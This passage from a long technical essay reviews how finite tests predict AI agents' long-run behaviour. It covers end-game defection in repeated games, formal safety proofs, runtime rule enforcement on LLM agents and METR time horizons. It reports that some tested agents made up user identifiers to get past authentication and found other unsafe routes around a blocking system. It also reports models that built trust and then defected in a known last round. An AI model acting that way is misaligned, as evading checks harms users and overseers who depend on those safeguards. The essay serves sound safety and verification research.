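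The order of the two limits matters. If we set ε to zero before lengthening the game, only permanent defection survives, but if we lengthen the game while ε is still positive, cooperation survives too. A sequel, *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986), gives a necessary and sufficient condition for similar approximations by any games with smaller sets of strategies.

Near-equilibria are less convincing close to the end of the game. Benoît and Krishna discuss the objection that a loss can be small compared with the whole game but large compared with what is left of it. Under grim trigger, the agent gives up only 2 out of about 3,000 in a 1,000-round game, but in the last round it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. An agent that chose its policy at the start might reasonably ignore the difference, but one that decides again in every round will face a choice between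 3 and 5 in round 1,000. If the other agent expects it to defect then, cooperation can unravel again.

An agent that can't single out the last round doesn't have this problem. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) studies players who must follow a rule with the same probability in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is stable in any such game of at least three rounds. A player that follows the rule slightly less often is about equally likely to defect first in any round. In a three-round game, this leaves one round of punishment on average. The player loses 2 in that round, which cancels the 2 gained by defecting. Seven's model may fairly describe an agent that doesn't keep track of how many rounds remain.

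### Reputation

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that cooperation can survive a known end if the agents are slightly unsure about each other. For example, an agent might give its partner a 10% chance of being committed to grim trigger and a 90% chance of always defecting.

- If the agent defects from the start of a T-round game, it earns T + 4 against the committed partner and T against the other, so T + 0.4 on average.
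- If it cooperates until its partner defects or the last round arrives, and defects from then on, it earns 3T + 2 against the committed partner and T − 1 against the other. The average is 1.2T − 0.7.

Starting with cooperation is better in a game of six rounds or more, but if the chance of a committed partner is only 1%, the game must last at least 51 rounds. A partner that isn't committed can foresee this, so it may benefit from acting like a committed one for most of the game. In the resulting equilibrium, agents cooperate to protect their reputations, then exploit the trust they have built when the end is near.

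Small doubts about the players make behaviour hard to predict. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a suitable small doubt can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure for itself. They suggested judging an outcome by how plausible the required doubt is. Benoît and Krishna proved that a single kind of doubt can support all these outcomes, even if it concerns only how players behave near the end of the game. They suggested calling this late behaviour "senility" instead of irrationality.

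### Finite games that sustain cooperation

Cooperation unravels in the prisoner's dilemma because both agents defect in the last round whatever happened before, so neither can be threatened with a worse last round. Such a threat is possible in other games. Suppose each agent can also walk away, and both lose 2 in any round where either does. If one agent walks away, the other can't improve its result, so both walking away is an equilibrium of a single round. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and each agent gets 3 more from it than from walking away.

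In a 10-round version, the agents can plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If either defects early, both walk away in every remaining round. An agent that defects in round 9 gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in the next, and defecting earlier loses more. Each agent earns 28 in total by following the plan, and neither ever has a reason to depart from it, even though both know exactly when the game will end.

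Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove that under weak conditions, equilibria of a long enough finite game can come close to any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure for itself. The main condition, which the prisoner's dilemma does not meet, is that for each player, the single-round game has two equilibria that give that player different payoffs.

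Their later work treats every repeated game as a finite game followed by an end-game, which may itself be finite or endless. Cooperation is possible if the end-game contains a severe enough threat. For AI agents, that threat might come from outside the game. For example, a developer might review the logs after the last round and replace any agent that defected. This could change an agent's behaviour in round 10 if its policy takes the risk of replacement into account.

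### How people play

People often cooperate in the early rounds of a game of known length and cooperate less as the end approaches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the last round at between 10% and 20%, citing earlier experiments that include those of Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018).

Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that players generally perceive even short games of known length as endless, so the endless game is the right model. Benoît and Krishna reply that this would not explain why people change their behaviour near the end. They think finite models with near-equilibria or uncertainty about the other player fit better.

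Pedro Dal Bó (2005) isolated the effect of a known end by having some people play for exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds and others play games that continued with a probability chosen to give the same average length. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated the experiment with six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The table shows how often players cooperated.

| Rounds (exact or average) | People, known end | People, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
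|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

The two versions in the first row are the same game, because a game with no chance of continuing lasts one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described a random end. Almost all of this difference comes from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time in the random-end version and 37.5% of the time in the other. People cooperated more when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, while the models' average barely changed. These models seem to have responded more to the description of the game than to its incentives.

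### Last-round behaviour in AI agents

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. The ten-round games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games about shared resources, and the instructions stated the number of rounds. Across these cooperation games, three models behaved very differently:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9, and fell to 0% in round 10.
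- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and still did so 56.9% of the time in round 10.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round.

Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the information about the end, though it didn't apply backward induction all the way to round 1. This wasn't necessarily an error, because it faced only scripted opponents in these trials, and the best policy against one that follows grim trigger is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. The model's written reasoning also changed in round 10, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

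Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards in such games. The decline in its cooperation over the ten rounds may have little to do with the known end. Opus 4.6 played only scripted opponents, some of which defect, and over all rounds it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. These rates alone would give a cooperation rate of 56.9% in any round if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the round before. Both models had only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so the exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between the models.

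The results also varied a lot between model generations. Overall cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. If a developer replaces the model underlying an agent that runs for years, the user may learn very little from earlier tests of the agent's cooperation.

Smaller models may not exploit a known last round at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6.

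The largest model, after training to follow instructions, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known end. Smaller models and versions without that training showed no such difference. No model reliably contributed less in the last round, even when the instructions identified it. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the largest model associates open-ended games with cooperation but doesn't reason about what a particular last round implies. The experiment covers only one family of models, and Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour shows that more capable models can respond to the last round.

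### When the players do not know the end

An experimenter can also be wrong about what the agents know. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their March 2026 benchmark, in which seven models played the prisoner's dilemma. The first release described games of random length, from 7 to 15 rounds, with a maximum that the players knew. It compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds, and the instructions gave the current round number but not when the game would end. The prediction therefore didn't apply, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison.

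Some models also ran out of their token allowance and returned empty answers, which the software recorded as defections. This affected 78% of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves. The empty answers made overall cooperation appear to decline to 76%, which could easily be mistaken for an end effect. Among valid answers, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout and was 89.5% in the last five rounds.

This high and steady rate is consistent with cooperation in an open-ended game. But there was no matching version with an announced end, so the rate can't show that hiding the end caused the cooperation, or that the models cooperated for the same reasons as grim-trigger players.

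### Interpreting a test with an announced end

If an agent cooperates for nine rounds and then defects in a tenth that it knows is the last, its earlier cooperation probably depended on expecting more rounds. The same agent might cooperate indefinitely with a partner it expects to meet again. But its user should be careful when the relationship is about to end, for example when a supplier's agent learns that the contract will not be renewed.

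Cooperation in the last round is harder to interpret, because the agent may value cooperation or may not have taken account of the end. One way to tell these apart is to give it a task in which taking advantage of the last round harms nobody, such as deciding whether a machine has enough time left to benefit from an upgrade. If the agent plans well there and still cooperates in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, it is less likely to have overlooked the end.

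If an agent defects from the first round of a test with an announced end, the tester learns little about how it would behave in open-ended dealings. An agent that always defects would do this, but so would one that reasons perfectly backward from the known end and would cooperate without it. The tester could tell the two apart by repeating the test with a high chance of continuing after each round and no maximum length.

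A fully hidden end avoids this problem, because the test is then just like the start of a longer game. The agents may still guess when the game will stop, and the test provides no direct evidence about later rounds. Assuming that the agents are rational does not make those rounds predictable. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that perfect equilibrium rules out almost no behaviour over a finite part of an endless game. So a tester who knew that two agents were perfectly rational still could not work out from 15 rounds of cooperation what they would do in the sixteenth.

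## Which properties can be proved for all time from a finite check?

Watching two agents cooperate for 15 rounds doesn't show what they will do in the sixteenth. A proof can cover every state a system might be in, not just the states it happened to visit. If the system starts in a safe state and no step can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one, it will stay safe however long it runs. This kind of argument works for some properties and not others.

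### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, for programs in which several processes run at once.

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

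- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation could repair.
- It is a liveness property if every finite stretch, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

By this definition, "every message gets an answer within 100 steps" is a safety property, even though it requires something to happen, because once a message has gone 100 steps without an answer, nothing later can undo the violation. Adding a deadline therefore turns a liveness property into a safety property.

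Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "delete the old newsletters, but nothing before the user approves". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the set of all runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. This set contains P and possibly some extra runs. In the newsletter example, the extra runs are those in which the agent never breaks the approval rule but also never deletes the old newsletters. The liveness part is the set of all runs except these extra ones. It is a liveness property because any finite stretch that could begin an extra run could also begin a run in P.

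### Why one bound for every length is enough

The earlier argument about unapproved deletions works for every safety property. Any run that violates the property first violates it at some finite step. By countable additivity, the probability of no violation by step n therefore converges to the probability of no violation ever, so a single bound on the former that holds for every n also holds for the latter.

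The same argument fails for "the agent eventually finishes clearing the inbox", because a run that never finishes has no step at which the property is first violated. After any number of steps, the agent could still finish later, so the event "nothing has ruled out success by step n" has probability 1 for every n. This is true even of an agent that never touches the inbox, so a bound of 100% for every finite length is compatible with no chance of ever finishing.

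Finite evidence can establish some liveness properties. If the agent clears the inbox within 500 steps with probability at least 95%, then the probability that it eventually clears the inbox is also at least 95%. But no finite run can confirm or refute "every message eventually gets an answer" if new messages keep arriving.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting state and has no step leading out of it. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever.

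In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The buffer has room for b messages, and he wants to show that the number in it, n, always stays between 0 and b. At the start n is 0. The first process adds a message only when n is below b, and the second removes one only when n is above 0, so no step can take n out of the range. The range therefore holds forever, whatever order the two processes take turns in. Lamport's actual program is harder, because checking the buffer and changing it are separate steps. He attaches a condition to each point in each process, and also shows that no step of one process can make a condition in the other false.

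A proof of liveness needs a different argument. Alpern and Schneider say that it depends on well-foundedness, so the proof must use a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall for ever. If the inbox holds 500 messages, no new ones arrive, and the agent files one at every step, it finishes after 500 steps. The argument fails if a new message can arrive at any step, because the number of messages then need not fall.

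### A counter that overflows

Suppose the email agent's software numbers each deletion request and files the user's approval under that number. Before deleting, it looks for an approval under the request's number and asks the user only if it finds none. It stores the number in 16 bits, so the numbers run from 0 to 65,535 and then start again at 0.

The software works correctly for 65,536 requests, but request 65,537 reuses the number 0. If the user approved the first request, the software finds that approval and deletes a different message without asking.

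Bounded model checking explores every possible run up to a chosen length. If it covers 10,000 requests, it will find no fault, even though it tries every possible sequence of user answers. The dissertation *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) warns that a fault can lie beyond any bound.

Induction finds this fault quickly. A natural candidate invariant is that no approval is on file under the current number or any higher one. This is true at the start. A request with number c adds at most an approval under c, and the software then moves on to c + 1, so the claim stays true unless c = 65,535. In that case the next number is 0, and the file may contain approvals under any number from 0 upwards. An automated solver looks for any state at which the step condition fails, so it can find this one without simulating the 65,535 requests before it.

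If the software discards each approval after using it, "there is no approval on file when a new request begins" is an invariant, and the software is safe forever. Storing the request number in 32 bits would only postpone the fault to request 4,294,967,297, about 136 years away at one request per second. That would satisfy most users, but the claim that the software is safe for all time would still be false.

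### Looking back over several steps

An induction proof can fail even when the system is correct, because the step condition also covers states that the system can never reach. Suppose a machine starts in state 0 and cycles through states 0, 1 and 2. It also has states 5, 6, 7 and 8, each leading to the next, and state 8 is a failure. Nothing leads from the cycle to these other states, so the machine never fails. But ordinary induction can't prove "the machine is not in state 8", because state 7 satisfies this claim and leads to 8.

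One remedy is to find a stronger invariant, here the set {0, 1, 2}. Another is k-induction, which requires two checks:

1. The first k states of every run are acceptable.
2. Any k acceptable states in a row are followed by another acceptable state.

In this example k = 4 is enough, because at most three states can come before state 8.

If the machine could also stay in state 5 for any number of steps, the induction step would fail for every k because of the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, 6, 7, 8. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, by Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, avoids this by considering only paths that never repeat a state. This misses no faults, since cutting the loops out of a path to a failure leaves a shorter path to the same failure. In a system with finitely many states, paths without repeats can't be longer than the number of states, so the check always gives an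 answer at some k. Most of the examples they tried needed only a fairly small k. They expected the method to be impractical for some systems, partly because the number of comparisons needed to rule out repeats grows with the square of the path length.

### Completeness thresholds

For some systems, finding no failure in any possible run up to a certain length proves that the system can never fail. This length is called a completeness threshold, and if the system can fail at all, it can fail within that many steps. For the overflowing counter, the threshold is 65,537 requests.

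The threshold is hard to find without already knowing where the faults are. According to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, the length of the longest path from the start that never repeats a state gives an upper bound, while the obvious upper bound grows exponentially with the number of bits in the system's state. The email agent's software uses 16 bits for the current number and at least one bit for each of the 65,536 places that can hold an approval, so the obvious bound is at least $2^{65{,}552}$, even though the shortest failing run has only 65,537 requests.

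This is the only case so far in which passing a check of limited length proves something about endless operation. It requires finitely many states, a known threshold, and a check of every possible run instead of a sample. A language model that reads at most a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a finite number of possible inputs, about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$. That count excludes anything stored outside the model, such as the emails in the user's inbox.

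### Short plans that stay safe for ever

An agent can also stay safe forever by repeatedly making short plans. In model predictive control, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. But each plan may be safe over those steps and still lead to a state from which no safe plan exists.

Suppose a car is 5.5 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per step. At each step it can change its speed by 1 and then moves at the new speed. A controller that looks two steps ahead can slow the car to 3 and then to 2, which leaves it half a metre from the wall. The plan avoids the wall for those two steps, but a crash was inevitable from the start, because the car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop.

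Requiring every plan to end with the car at a standstill solves this problem. After taking the first step of a plan, the controller always has another valid plan, because it can carry out the remaining steps and then stay still. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. If the car has a valid plan at the start, then by induction it always has one and never hits the wall. The requirement also limits the car's speed to 1 metre per step with a two-step window, though a longer window allows higher speeds.

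Planning over a moving window made an earlier agent postpone collecting its prize for ever. Each of the car's plans also ends with something that may never happen, a stop, but this does no harm because the stop is only a fallback. The guarantee therefore covers only safety, since a car that stays parked also satisfies it. If the road is slippery, the rest of the old plan may no longer work, so each plan must also leave enough room for every possible disturbance.

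### Certificates for random systems

If chance affects the system, there may be no useful set of states that it never leaves. We can instead try to assign each state a risk score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Such a score is called a supermartingale certificate, because a supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average, given everything that has happened so far.

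*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states the key result, Ville's inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Equivalently, one that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1.

To see why, suppose we freeze the score when it reaches 1 or at step n, whichever comes first. Its expected value is still at most 0.01. The frozen score is at least 1 in every run that reached 1 and at least 0 in all the others, so the probability of reaching 1 by step n is at most 0.01. This bound is the same for every n, so by the result about safety properties it also holds for the endless run.

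The guarantee is much weaker if the score can rise on average, even slightly. If it can rise by an average of 0.00001 per step, the same argument bounds the probability of failure within n steps by 0.01 + 0.00001n. This bound is 2% at 1,000 steps, 11% at 10,000 and 100% at 99,000, at which point it gives no guarantee.

For example, suppose a robot starts 7 metres from a cliff. At each step it moves 1 metre towards the edge with probability 1/3 and 1 metre away with probability 2/3. Let the score be $2^{-d}$, where d is the robot's distance from the edge in metres. Moving closer doubles the score and moving away halves it, so the expected next score equals the current score multiplied by 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The robot's probability of ever falling is therefore at most $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%.

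If there is a wall 10 metres from the edge, a robot at the wall stays where it is whenever it tries to move further away. The score at the wall rises by about 0.0003 on average, and the bound becomes uninformative after about 3,050 steps. No better score can restore the guarantee, because this robot is certain to fall eventually. From any position, it has some chance of taking ten steps in a row towards the edge, and it gets unlimited opportunities to do so.

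In a system with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, the chance of never failing equals the chance of reaching, without failing first, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave. A guarantee for all time therefore still depends on such an invariant set, even if the system starts outside it.

Supermartingales can prove liveness too. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops when it is within 1 unit. Each step moves it 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 and 0.01 back with probability 1/4, so its distance from the target falls by an average of 0.005 per step. The robot is therefore certain to arrive, and takes about 9/0.005 = 1,800 steps on average.

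They then add a slope to part of the route, which increases the chance of slipping back. Even a slight slope invalidates the certificate, because the distance no longer falls by 0.005 everywhere, but the robot may still arrive. If the chance of slipping rises from 25% to 35% at the steepest point, the distance still falls by at least 0.003 per step on average, and a certificate with that smaller number would work. A certificate is only as reliable as its model of the world, so Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm if the deployed system seems to break the certificate's conditions.

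### Learned certificates

For complicated systems, researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates. A network can represent the score because the score can be any function, but they must still show that it meets the required conditions in every relevant state, not just those used in training.

*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns certificates for safety, for reaching a goal, and for reaching a goal while avoiding danger. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns certificates for this last property in random systems that change continuously and have at least 10 variables. Its guarantees hold at a confidence level that can be set as high as one likes. Earlier methods for systems that move in steps mostly handled only a few variables, because they divided the state space into small pieces.

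*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concern a much broader class, the ω-regular properties, which includes combinations of safety and liveness such as "every request eventually gets an answer, and no deletion happens without approval".

Ten variables may be enough to describe a vehicle's motion, but they are not enough to describe a user's correspondence. Nobody has a model that gives the probability of every email the user might receive or every reply the language model might write. Without one, nobody can check whether a risk score falls on average.

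### Enforcing an invariant on a language-model agent

A developer can avoid modelling the agent by using software that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any action that would break a rule. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for writing such rules and software that checks them before each action.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, extend this idea to rules about the order of actions. For example, an agent may look up a customer's order only after identifying the customer and confirming that the order belongs to them. Their system, Agent-C, records every tool call. When the language model proposes a new call, a solver checks whether the record with that call added could still satisfy the rules. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate a different one.

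Agent-C's central theorem is that if the record complied before a call and Agent-C allows the call, the record still complies afterwards. This is the step condition for an inductive invariant. If the rules can be satisfied at all, the empty record complies at the start, so the record complies after any number of calls. The proof does not depend on how the language model or the user behaves, because a forbidden call fails the check whatever led to it. With Agent-C, the email agent that forgot the approval rule as the conversation went on would still be unable to delete anything without approval.

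In tests on retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perfect compliance follows from the theorem wherever the formal rules capture the written policy, so the rise in task completion is more informative. The share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

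*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that runtime checks give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. This is a fair description of how far the checks look ahead, since a check on the next call can't detect whether the agent is heading for a dead end, as the car that planned two steps ahead was. But a rule that holds after every allowed call holds for the whole run, so the length of the run is not the main limitation.

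### Duties that can wait for ever

Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". It allows a call if the agent could still satisfy the rule afterwards. Kamath and colleagues assume that every run ends, and Agent-C checks for unmet requirements when the agent tries to stop. An agent that never tries to stop could leave every file open forever without breaking the rule.

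He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, check such duties before the agent acts. The language model first writes a plan with branches for different results, and a program verifier checks three things:

- Every tool call meets the tool's requirements.
- The plan can't get stuck partway.
- Every possible path satisfies the policy.

If the policy requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the verifier confirms that it does so on every path that completes the task. During execution, a second check blocks any call that would break a rule, in case the model departs from its plan.

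This works for liveness because the plans contain no loops, so every path ends. An agent with no planned end would need an endless series of such plans, each meeting its duties before the next began. Each duty would then be met within a plan, provided the agent completes its plans, which He and colleagues don't guarantee. On 207 tasks with four language models, they found no rule violations, but on a set of long file-handling tasks the agents succeeded only 9.3% to 18.6% of the time.

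Adding a deadline would turn "close the file eventually" into the safety property "close the file within 100 steps". Blocking the agent's calls isn't enough to enforce this property, because the agent can miss the deadline by doing nothing. The enforcing software needs a fallback it can carry out itself, such as closing the file at step 100. For an email that needs a thoughtful answer, the best fallback may be to pass it to a person.

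### What the rules leave out

A check that catches most violations gives a much weaker guarantee than an exact one. If a filter has an independent 94% chance of blocking each unsafe action, it has about a 48% chance of blocking 12 in a row and a 0.2% chance of blocking 100 in a row. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication, or found other unsafe routes when the system blocked the first.

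Even an exact check covers only what its rules describe. If the rule covers only the "delete" command, an email agent could still get messages deleted by moving them to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. The record of approvals must also come from the user, not from the agent's account of what the user said.

Writing the rules is a major source of error. In one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. In the study by He and colleagues, people checked the rules. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 rules. The researchers still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they audited the results.

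Agent-C compares each call with a record that grows for as long as the agent runs. If the agent never stops, the developer would eventually have to replace the full record with a summary, such as a list of the approvals still in force. The summary would then need its own invariant, or it could fail in the same way as the 16-bit counter.

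## What do success rates on tasks of limited length say about longer runs?

A developer can enforce a rule such as "never delete without approval" at every step, but no rule can make an agent fix a bug or answer an email well. People therefore judge an agent's competence by its success rates in tests that take minutes or hours. What these rates imply about days or weeks of work depends on how the chance of failure changes during a task, which is hard to determine.

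### METR's 50% time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating an agent by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long humans typically take. METR has since applied this measure to dozens of models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used before November 2026. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an estimate if there are no reliable times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In the form that Zhao uses, the curve is

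$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, not running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a 2-hour task might take much less time for someone who already knows the project.

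METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By this standard, an email agent that runs for a year may never do a long task, since each message takes a person a few minutes. We can infer little from its time horizon about whether it will still follow its instructions after 100,000 messages.

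### Where the measurements stand

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly measured time horizons have grown. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do almost everything in the test. The test also had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were estimated, not measured.

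According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations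 useful.

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the update. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So an estimate such as a 16-hour horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if the trend is right.

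### A half-life for agents

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work that nobody checks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to higher levels of reliability. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute that a human would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially:

$$S(t)=0.5^{\,t/h}.$$

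The 50% horizon h is now a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. If Monday's and Tuesday's work form one task that fails when either part fails, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's part has a 25% chance of completing the whole task.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. This is about a third of h for 80% and about 1/69 of h for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 83 seconds. Its horizon would have to double about six times for it to reach 99% on 16-hour tasks. That would take about three and a half years if the horizon doubled every seven months, or about two years if it doubled every four months.

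Ord's constant-hazard model fitted METR's first data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. He didn't claim that the hazard was exactly constant or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks.

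METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to faults in the tasks, since even a perfect agent would score 99% if 1 task in 100 were broken. The 14-minute figure is an extrapolation from a curve, and no one has checked it directly by experiment.

The constant-hazard model didn't fit people's results in the same data. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, it should have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

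### The case for a falling hazard

Later analyses found the same slower decline in AI agents. Fergus Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, a standard family in survival analysis:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here, s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

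A falling hazard would help on long runs, since an agent that got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail in the next few. But it makes high reliability harder to reach on short tasks, because more of the risk comes at the start. The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
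| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6.3% |
| METR's form, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 9.1% |

The curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 17, and their predictions for 160-hour tasks differ by a factor of about 90. Pranay Mahendrakar, whose preprint Zhao cites, similarly concludes that the trend in the 50% horizon barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast about high reliability depends on it.

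All three curves also approach zero as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the hazard in METR's form is 1/(h + t), which falls but adds up to infinity, like the hazard of 1/(t + 1) in the earlier example of an agent that is certain to fail. The limit of zero follows from the formulas people chose to fit. Data from tasks of up to 16 hours can't show whether a real agent's hazards have a finite sum.

Human time may also be a poor unit for hazard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. If the hazard per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeds on 98% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 74% of 30-minute ones. Outside this range, difficulty rose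 steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The curves describe success across many tasks, so their shape depends on how the tasks differ as well as on what happens within each one.

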